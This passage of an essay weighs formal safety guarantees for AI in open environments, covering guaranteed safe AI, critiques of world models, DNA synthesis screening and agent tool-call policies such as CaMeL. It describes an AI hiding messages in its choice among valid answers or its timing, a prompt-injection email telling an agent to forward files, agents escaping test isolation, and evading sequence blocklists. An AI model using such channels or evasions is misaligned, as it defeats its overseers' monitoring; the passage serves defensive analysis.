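Even rare rule violations add up. Suppose a car has 1,000 encounters a day in which its safety depends on somebody else obeying a rule, and people break that rule once in 10,000 encounters. The safety proof's assumption then fails about once every ten days. Most of these failures will be harmless, because the other person also tries to avoid a crash. But the proof does not include those efforts, so it can't be used to estimate how many failures end in a collision.

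### Can data supply the bound instead?

If written rules are unreliable, we might try to learn from data what people actually do. This can work well for large groups, as it does for electricity demand, but individuals are much harder to predict.

The Fragile Families Challenge tested this on life outcomes. Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel and colleagues (2020) report the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The data came from a long-running study of more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine. 160 research teams used these data to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted. The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored their predictions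 on other families.

The score, R², was 0 for a model that predicted the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect model. The best models reached about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They did only slightly better than a simple four-variable benchmark.

A model with an R² of 0.2 removes 20 per cent of the squared error, which reduces the typical error by only about 11 per cent. Suppose that grades, on a scale from 1 to 4, have a standard deviation of 0.7. With no information about a child, a 95 per cent prediction range for the child's grades would be about 2.7 points wide. The best model would narrow it to about 2.5 points, which still covers most of the scale.

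This shows that thousands of variables and many skilled teams do not guarantee a useful prediction. It does not show that people are unpredictable in general. Predicting a teenager's grades six years ahead is very different from predicting where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and better data might help.

More recent models of behaviour use large language models. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained one on more than 10 million choices made by some 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. In nearly all of these experiments, it predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used two-hour interviews to build a simulated version of each participant. The simulations predicted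 participants' answers to a social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

The second result is measured relative to how often people repeat their own answers, so the raw accuracy is lower. If people repeat their answers 80 per cent of the time, the simulations are right 68 per cent of the time. That may be very useful to a researcher trying out a questionnaire. But a safety proof depends on the unusual choices to which the model assigns a low probability, and an average score is weak evidence of how well the model predicts those.

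Such a model could output a set of possible actions instead of a single prediction, and we could widen the set until it contained 99.9 per cent of the actions in a test. As with the brake experiments, this would support a statistical guarantee for new cases from the same source. If a car had 1,000 encounters a day, about one action a day would still fall outside the set. New cases also may not come from the same source, because people can change their behaviour in response to the car.

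### When people respond to the forecast

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise a version of this problem when they argue against relying on simulators. Suppose a simulator predicts one driving program's accident rate to within one in a billion. Engineers then change the program, and the new version occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers. The simulator may not include this confusion, because the old program never caused it. Its accuracy for the old program is therefore little evidence that it will be accurate for the new one.

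Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). For example, past data may show that unemployment is lower when inflation is higher, so a government might accept more inflation to increase employment. But the past relationship depended on what people expected under the old policy. Once workers and firms expect the higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment can disappear.

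Lucas's point also applies on roads. If self-driving cars always leave 66 m in front of them, other drivers may learn to move into the gap. Each time, the self-driving car has to drop back. Data collected before such cars were common would underestimate how often this happens. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, makes a similar argument about crossing the road. Pedestrians now hold back partly because a driver might not stop. If they know that a self-driving car will always stop, they have less reason to wait.

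*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of feedback mathematically. A prediction is performative if using it changes what it predicts. One response is to keep retraining the model on the latest data, and the paper works out the conditions under which this converges.

For a simple example, let f be the forecast percentage of pedestrians who will step out in front of a car. The cars slow down more when f is higher, which encourages more people to step out, so that the true percentage is

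2 + sf,

where s measures how strongly people respond. If s is 0.5 and the first forecast is 2 per cent, the true figure turns out to be 3 per cent. When the engineers update the forecast to 3 per cent, the figure becomes 3.5 per cent, and after more updates it settles at 4 per cent. If s is 1.2, the successive figures are 4.4, 7.3 and 10.7 per cent, and they keep growing until the formula no longer applies.

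Under the general theorem, retraining likewise settles down if the data shift by less than γ/β for each unit of change in the model, where γ and β describe the curvature and smoothness of the error measure used in training. With squared error, as in this example, the threshold is 1. Estimating s is difficult because engineers have to change the system to see how people react. Even when retraining settles down, the result may not be safe. In the first case, the forecast ends up accurate, but twice as many people step out as the engineers first expected.

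Institutions can produce much stronger feedback. A bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash, because on a normal day few customers want their money back. But if customers think that others are about to withdraw, they have a reason to withdraw first. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. A bound based on years of ordinary withdrawals would have been tight, but it would have failed that day. Total deposits are a sound bound on withdrawals, but a bank that kept enough cash to cover them could not lend any of the money.

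### Limits that do hold

Some statements about people are reliable enough to use in a proof. The fastest sprinters reach about 12 m/s, so nobody on foot 36 m from a road can reach it in less than three seconds. A car that will have passed by then can safely ignore anyone at that distance. Such limits help most over short times, because the area a person can reach grows with the square of the time.

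Under the international standard ISO 13855, factory engineers calculate how far a sensor that detects people must be from a dangerous machine. They assume people walk towards the machine at 1.6 m/s. If the machine takes half a second to stop, the sensor must be at least 0.8 m away (6 m for a sprinter), plus an allowance for how far a person can reach before being detected. The shorter distance is practical because factories can control who enters and forbid running, but it therefore relies on people following rules rather than on a physical limit.

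Equipment can also enforce limits on people. A household with a 100 A main fuse and a 230 V supply cannot keep drawing much more than 23 kW, whatever its members do. This bound is useful for a single cable but far too loose for planning a grid, because for a million homes that use an average of 1 kW each, it allows 23 times the usual demand.

Contracts provide a bound of this kind only if something prevents people from breaking them. If a bank's computer refuses every payment that would take a card's balance over its limit, the cardholder's debt from card payments cannot exceed that limit, provided that the computer works and every payment goes through it. A contract that only charges a penalty for overspending leaves the cardholder free to overspend. To use it in a proof, we would have to assume that the penalty deters everyone.

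## How far can such guarantees reach for AI acting in open environments?

AI agents are programs that use a language model to decide what to do next. They can send messages, change files and buy things, and no equation of motion describes the effects of those actions. Dalrymple and colleagues still want powerful AI systems to come with the kind of guarantee that engineers seek for trains and aircraft, and they call their approach guaranteed safe AI.

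In this design, the AI proposes an output, such as a plan or a piece of software, rather than acting on the world directly. A verifier lets the output through only after showing that it meets a safety specification in a world model. As with the Simplex architecture, nobody has to understand how the AI works internally.

### The argument and its contested premise

The case for this approach comes down to five premises:

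1. AI systems that could cause serious harm should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety, because society already demands strong evidence for aircraft and nuclear power stations.
2. Testing alone cannot provide the guarantee. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release.
3. A proof can provide the guarantee if the world model is sound, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen.
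4. A sound model does not have to be exact, so engineers can build one even for surroundings they cannot predict in detail.
5. A sound model of an open environment can also be tight enough for the AI to do useful work.

Most of the dispute is about the fifth premise. The fourth is easy to satisfy on its own, because a model that allows every outcome is sound, but its bounds rule nothing out.

To support their case, Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. This is a good reason to prefer calculation to trial and error. But the modern figure is a failure rate, not a proof of safety, and bridge engineers can choose designs they know how to analyse. The precedent is therefore weak evidence about environments nobody designed.

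They also argue more directly that good enough models of the open world are possible. The AI systems that worry them most could carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires accurate predictions. If such an AI can exist, they reason, so can a sufficiently accurate world model.

This argument leaves out a difference between planning and proving safety. A planner needs accurate predictions only along the path it chooses, and it can choose a predictable path and correct its mistakes on the way. A safety proof has to cover every path. For example, a driver crossing a city needs to know only one open route, but a proof that no car can reach a certain street has to account for every open route.

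### A ladder of world models

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data and the program |
| 1 | A simulator learned from data, whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Cause-and-effect models from a machine-learning system, which people test against models that scientists have proposed |
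| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

Simple software can reach even Level 5. For example, a proof that a program sorts any list into alphabetical order holds regardless of what the words refer to.

The paper places models that engineers build by hand, like those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5, which seems too high. The train model described earlier contains resistance constants from experiments, and nobody has derived the whole model from fundamental physics, so it fits the paper's definition of level 3 better. If that is right, even the best models in this field fall short of level 4, and they differ from a model of an open environment less in rigour than in how tight their bounds are.

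One system can combine models with different levels of rigour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a rigorous model for a machine's sensors and a weaker one for its dealings with people. They doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to inspect, so they propose a non-deterministic model, which gives a set of possible behaviours for each person without assigning them probabilities. The verifier must then check that the specification holds for all of them.

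Suppose an AI agent buys parts for a factory, and the model of its environment allows for any supplier behavior, including lying, delivering late or keeping the money. The verifier can still prove that the agent never exceeds its budget, because spending depends only on the agent's own payments. It cannot prove that the parts will arrive. To prove that, engineers would have to assume that suppliers won't do certain things, and they would need a reason to trust that assumption.

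### Does a sound model need complete data?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that engineers lack the rules and measurements needed to build the models that guaranteed safe AI would require. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and engineers have no complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software was free of certain faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself.

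Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. About half of all such missions have failed. On these figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

Even with complete rules, a prediction requires data on the present state of the world. Dickson describes how Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. He concludes that the data needed for strong guarantees against most AI threats will not be available in the near term.

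Ammann (2025), one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a guarantee does not need this much detail. Ammann gives the example of a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees, which can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. Similarly, engineers can replace an unknown starting state with a range that contains it, or leave out small-scale processes that do not affect the specification.

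Her reply answers the claim that proofs need complete data. Kabra and colleagues' train controller, for instance, does not need the weight of every car if it has a sound lower limit on the braking. But whether a range of values is enough depends on how the system behaves afterwards. A small range stays small in a damped system, but a single word can change the course of a conversation, so a model that starts with a small range of possible mental states for a person may soon have to allow for nearly every reply that person could give.

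Ammann's other example shows how hard it is to get a bound from a good approximation. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This simplification was good enough for the robot to win 13 of its 29 matches against people, including all those against beginners, but its error has no certified limit, as Ammann acknowledges. The example is evidence that simple models can be useful, which few critics deny, but not that they can give sound and tight bounds.

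Dickson also complains that supporters promise failure rates of zero, when the most anyone could get is a rough estimate. Ammann calls this a false choice, because a verifier could also prove that the chance of failure is at most 1 per cent, or run a calculation whose estimate is certain to approach the right answer if it runs long enough. The second result is weaker, because the estimate's error may be unknown when the calculation stops.

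### What would a bound on persuasion look like?

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software testing library Hypothesis, supports formal verification as one safety method among several. But he objects that developers who rely on a world model must still show that it matches reality. He would rather they spent the time listing specific threats and explaining why each one would or would not cause harm.

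In a comment on Ammann's post, collected in *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*, Hatfield-Dodds says that supporters talk about well-understood, closed domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about current or near-future AI in general when they argue that it is important. He also calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can avoid being vacuous.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, broadly agrees. Ammann had stated that the approach is meant for AI systems capable of exploiting human psychology. In a reply listed in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, Shah asks, "Can you sketch out how one produces a sound overapproximation of human psychology?" He also asks how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit it.

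One partial answer, in Ammann's post, is to limit how much information the AI can send. Suppose the verifier proves that an answer is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information, and it cannot hide a message in the way it writes the answer.

When several answers are acceptable, an AI can send a message through its choice among them. If 1,000 timetables meet the specification, choosing one carries about 10 bits, so fifty such choices could carry 500 bits, enough for a short sentence. Engineers could remove the choice by asking for the cheapest timetable, but they would have to prove that no other timetable is as cheap, which is much harder than proving that a timetable is safe. For power grids, cost bounds often prove only that a plan is within 1 per cent of the cheapest, and many different plans may fall within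 that margin.

Another commenter on the post takes the idea further and suggests modelling people as safe from any message below a certain number of bits, but admits that nobody knows the number. The AI could also send extra information through the time it takes to answer. Even a sound limit would rule out ordinary conversation, because a 200-word answer carries around 1,000 bits at about one bit per letter, a common estimate for English text.

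The reply therefore works for an AI that solves precisely stated problems, but not for one that advises people in ordinary language. Ammann accepts this limit and does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on how individuals behave, unless their behavior averages out, as it does in electricity demand. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well.

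This concession makes the proposal more plausible but much narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues' own examples include household robots, medical advice and interventions to stabilise the climate. In each, success depends on how people respond. Shah asked what share of valuable work AI systems could do if they were limited to tasks with provable answers, and Ammann's list of suitable domains does not answer this question.

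### Short horizons and monitors

Ammann accepts that engineers may only be able to verify an AI system's behaviour a short time ahead. The system could run for that time and then stop unless the verifier approves the next period. Black-Box Simplex already works this way, checking one command and a fallback plan before each step.

The method depends on having a safe state to return to, and some actions do not leave one. Operators can restore a database from a backup after an agent changes it, but if the agent sends a confidential file to a journalist, stopping it a second later does not bring the file back. A short horizon limits how far a train can travel before the next check, but people can remember a message long after that check. For irreversible actions, the world model therefore has to cover everything that matters after the action, however soon the next check takes place.

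Hatfield-Dodds likes runtime monitors more than any other part of the proposal, but he thinks they would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. The engineering cases suggest that monitors would still be useful, because even a correct proof rests on assumptions that they can check. To do this, they need a measurable sign that an assumption has failed. A pressure sensor can show that a brake is weak, but it is much less clear what a sensor for manipulation would measure, or whether it would respond before the manipulated person had acted.

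Ammann also points out that safety specifications can be much narrower than a complete account of human values. They can forbid particular states in a particular setting, such as an overloaded power line, without defining harm in general. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that such a general definition is difficult, and warn that a measurable substitute for harm may match people's judgements in normal use but fail once a capable AI optimises for that measure. A rule against overloaded lines is safer in this respect because the overload is itself what engineers want to prevent.

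### Can AI build the models?

Supporters expect AI to make this work much easier. Goldhaber and Omohundro, in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, wrote that many researchers expected AI systems to prove theorems at PhD level in about two years. Ammann cites an increase in scores from 26 to 63 per cent in one year on miniF2F, a set of competition problems in formal mathematics. AI systems have since become much stronger at mathematics, so the optimism about proofs looks justified.

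*Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how AI could write verified software, an approach the speaker calls "vericoding". People write a formal specification, and an AI writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it. A small, trusted program then checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI or read what it wrote.

Dickson accepts that AI is likely to help with proofs, but he sees much less evidence that it will help with models. A program can check a proof without data from the world, but somebody has to compare a model with the world to check it, and a faster theorem prover does not speed up that comparison. At T2 Laboratories, an AI assistant might have suggested that the solvent could decompose, but the company would still have had to heat a sample to find out when.

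Ammann proposes AI assistants that draft parts of a model, point out contradictions and produce surprising examples for human experts to judge. She does not want to automate the whole task, because an error or deliberate deception by the AI could then enter the model unnoticed. Her plan makes good use of AI where experts know the subject well and lack only time, but their approval adds little assurance when they do not know what people or institutions will do, however good the draft is.

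In a comment on Dickson's post, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the original paper, agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but draws a different conclusion. He expects much more powerful adversaries within the next decade, and AI that is much better at mathematics to help defend against them. He thinks only mathematical proof can protect a system against every attack such an adversary could attempt.

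That is a strong argument for investing in proofs, since tests are particularly weak against an opponent who looks for the cases they missed. But greater danger does not make a tight model of an open environment any more likely to exist.

### Three different claims about DNA

DNA synthesis shows why the two sides often talk past each other. Laboratories order DNA sequences from companies or make them on their own machines, and an AI could help somebody design a dangerous one. A proof about a synthesis machine might establish any of three things:

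- The machine makes only sequences on an approved list.
- It never makes sequences on a forbidden list.
- It makes a sequence only if the sequence is harmless.

Hatfield-Dodds reads a paper by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark as demanding proof that a sequence is harmless. In his talk, he says such a proof would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replies under Ammann's post that he and Tegmark never proposed this. They assumed that a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and that the machine would have to be incapable of making any others.

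Omohundro's reply is fair for his paper with Tegmark, as he describes it, but the critics' objection still applies to an example in another paper he co-wrote, with Dalrymple and colleagues. In that example, an AI verifies whether the risk of harmful applications of a given sequence stays below a conservative bound. Its world model is the relationship between molecular structure and disease.

Proving that the machine accepts only orders on the approved list requires no biology. A program compares each order with the list, letter by letter, and refuses it if there is no match. Engineers know how to verify such software, and the bound is as tight as possible because the machine accepts everything on the list and nothing else.

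The restriction falls on users instead, because researchers who invent new sequences would have to wait for approval. DNA has four letters, so there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 50 letters, and no board could review more than a tiny fraction of them. The proof also covers only what leaves the machine. If a customer joins several approved pieces into something dangerous, the machine has still met its specification. The board would have to consider such combinations, and that judgement does depend on biology.

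A list of forbidden sequences allows more research but is easier to evade. Most of the building blocks of proteins can be spelled several ways in DNA. If each has three spellings on average, a protein with 100 building blocks has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible spellings, and a rule that forbids one exact sequence blocks only one of them. Checking the protein itself catches all of these spellings, but a slightly altered protein may be just as dangerous.

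Dickson argues that to prove a new sequence is harmless, scientists would have to simulate its effects on a whole human body for years. The body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes.

Ammann proposes an over-approximation that would need far less calculation. For a virus, scientists would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model only a tiny patch of the cell's membrane. If no pair could help the virus enter a cell, the virus could not infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful sequences, such as certain gene therapies, because they have to enter cells.

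This is a good example of how to look for a bound, because it replaces a question about the whole body with one about a single necessary step. As stated, though, the test leaves out sugars. Influenza viruses attach to sialic acid, a sugar on the surface of cells, so a model that included only proteins could miss them. It would fail for the same reason as T2's understanding of its reactor, which also lacked a mechanism. Scientists could add sugars to the model, but they would then need a reason to believe that nothing else was missing.

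The test also covers only viral infection, so it would miss a sequence that encodes a toxin, which bacteria could produce in a tank. Ammann acknowledges that her wider plan, which includes a store of antibodies against possible threats, is beyond current capabilities. An approved list is practical to build now, but a general proof of harmlessness is still a research goal.

### From a proof to a physical machine

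Even the approved list depends on hardware. In another talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark makes the strongest claim for what hardware could provide. He wants proofs that certain harms are impossible under the laws of physics, which no AI can break, however intelligent.

The design of a DNA synthesis machine, not the laws of physics, would prevent it from making smallpox DNA, so a safety proof also has to show that the machine matches its design. Dickson asks how a buyer could know this without taking the machine apart, or how the user of an online AI service could know which system was answering. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to a particular device, and hardware that reveals tampering.

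Such guarantees seem partly achievable for AI in open environments, but they require further assumptions about factories and chips. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. For instance, repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can change data stored in neighbouring rows. A proof about a program assumes that only instructions change its data, and this attack makes that assumption false.

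### Safeguarded AI

The main public attempt to build these tools is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared. The original plan was to develop mathematical languages and software for writing world models and specifications, build AI systems that would help to produce models and proofs, and run trials in practical applications.

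According to Ammann, one strand of the programme funds researchers to develop a modelling language that can express several kinds of uncertainty. A single model could then use probabilities where engineers have data and sets of possibilities where they do not. The language could make assumptions easier to inspect and change, but it would not shrink the sets, so it addresses the fourth premise of the argument more than the fifth.

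In early 2025, Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and ARIA and others were funding projects that would test the idea. But the commenter agreed that no demonstration was compelling yet.

A convincing demonstration in an open environment would need a correct proof, a setting in which people act freely, a bound stated in advance, and an AI doing work that somebody would pay for. Independent researchers would then have to check that events stayed within the model, as Lützow and colleagues did with their brakes. A demonstration on a power grid or in a warehouse would be valuable, but it would mostly confirm what supporters and critics already agree on.

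### Rules for what an agent may do

A more modest kind of guarantee has developed quickly since 2025. An AI agent affects the world through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, such as to send a file to a particular address. A checker can compare each request with a formal policy before anything happens. AgentSpec, a language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun presented in 2025, lets developers write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. A rule might make an agent ask its user before deleting a file.

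In December 2025, Amazon announced a service that checks agents' tool calls against policies written in Cedar, a language for access rules. Cedar's developers have used a proof assistant to prove some general properties of the language. For example, Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) addresses attacks in which a web page or email contains instructions meant for the agent. The paper's system, CaMeL, uses two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted text but cannot call tools. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each tool call against the policy before making it.

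Suppose a user asks CaMeL to summarise an email, and the email contains an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger. The program is complete before either model reads the email, so the instruction cannot add a step to it. False statements in the email can still end up in the summary, and CaMeL does not prevent the user from believing them.

These methods prove things about permitted actions, not about their consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly distinguish specifications about a system's outputs from specifications about the outcomes. A proof about outcomes usually needs a model of human behaviour, while a proof about outputs needs none.

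The rules still have to account for how actions add up. Suppose a shop lets an agent give refunds of up to £100. Every refund of £99 obeys the rule, but 200 of them cost the shop £19,800. A better policy is to keep a running total and refuse any refund that would take the day's total above £1,000. This limit is an invariant, like the distance a train keeps clear for braking, and it is tight because the agent can refund the full £1,000. It holds even if every customer lies, but it cannot ensure that the refunds go to customers who deserve them.

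Checking an agent's actions limits their consequences least when the agent has general tools. If a policy lets an agent run any program it writes, running the program counts as one permitted action, but the program may do anything the computer allows. Developers can run such programs on an isolated computer, but the guarantee then depends on the isolation. In mid-2026, AI agents under test reached real organisations' systems although their developers had assumed the tests were isolated.

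Like the guards described earlier, a policy protects only if every request goes through the checker. Engineers can confirm this for a reactor with one feed valve by tracing the pipes and wires, but for an agent with access to a large computer network, they need a complete list of connections, including any created by mistakes in configuration.
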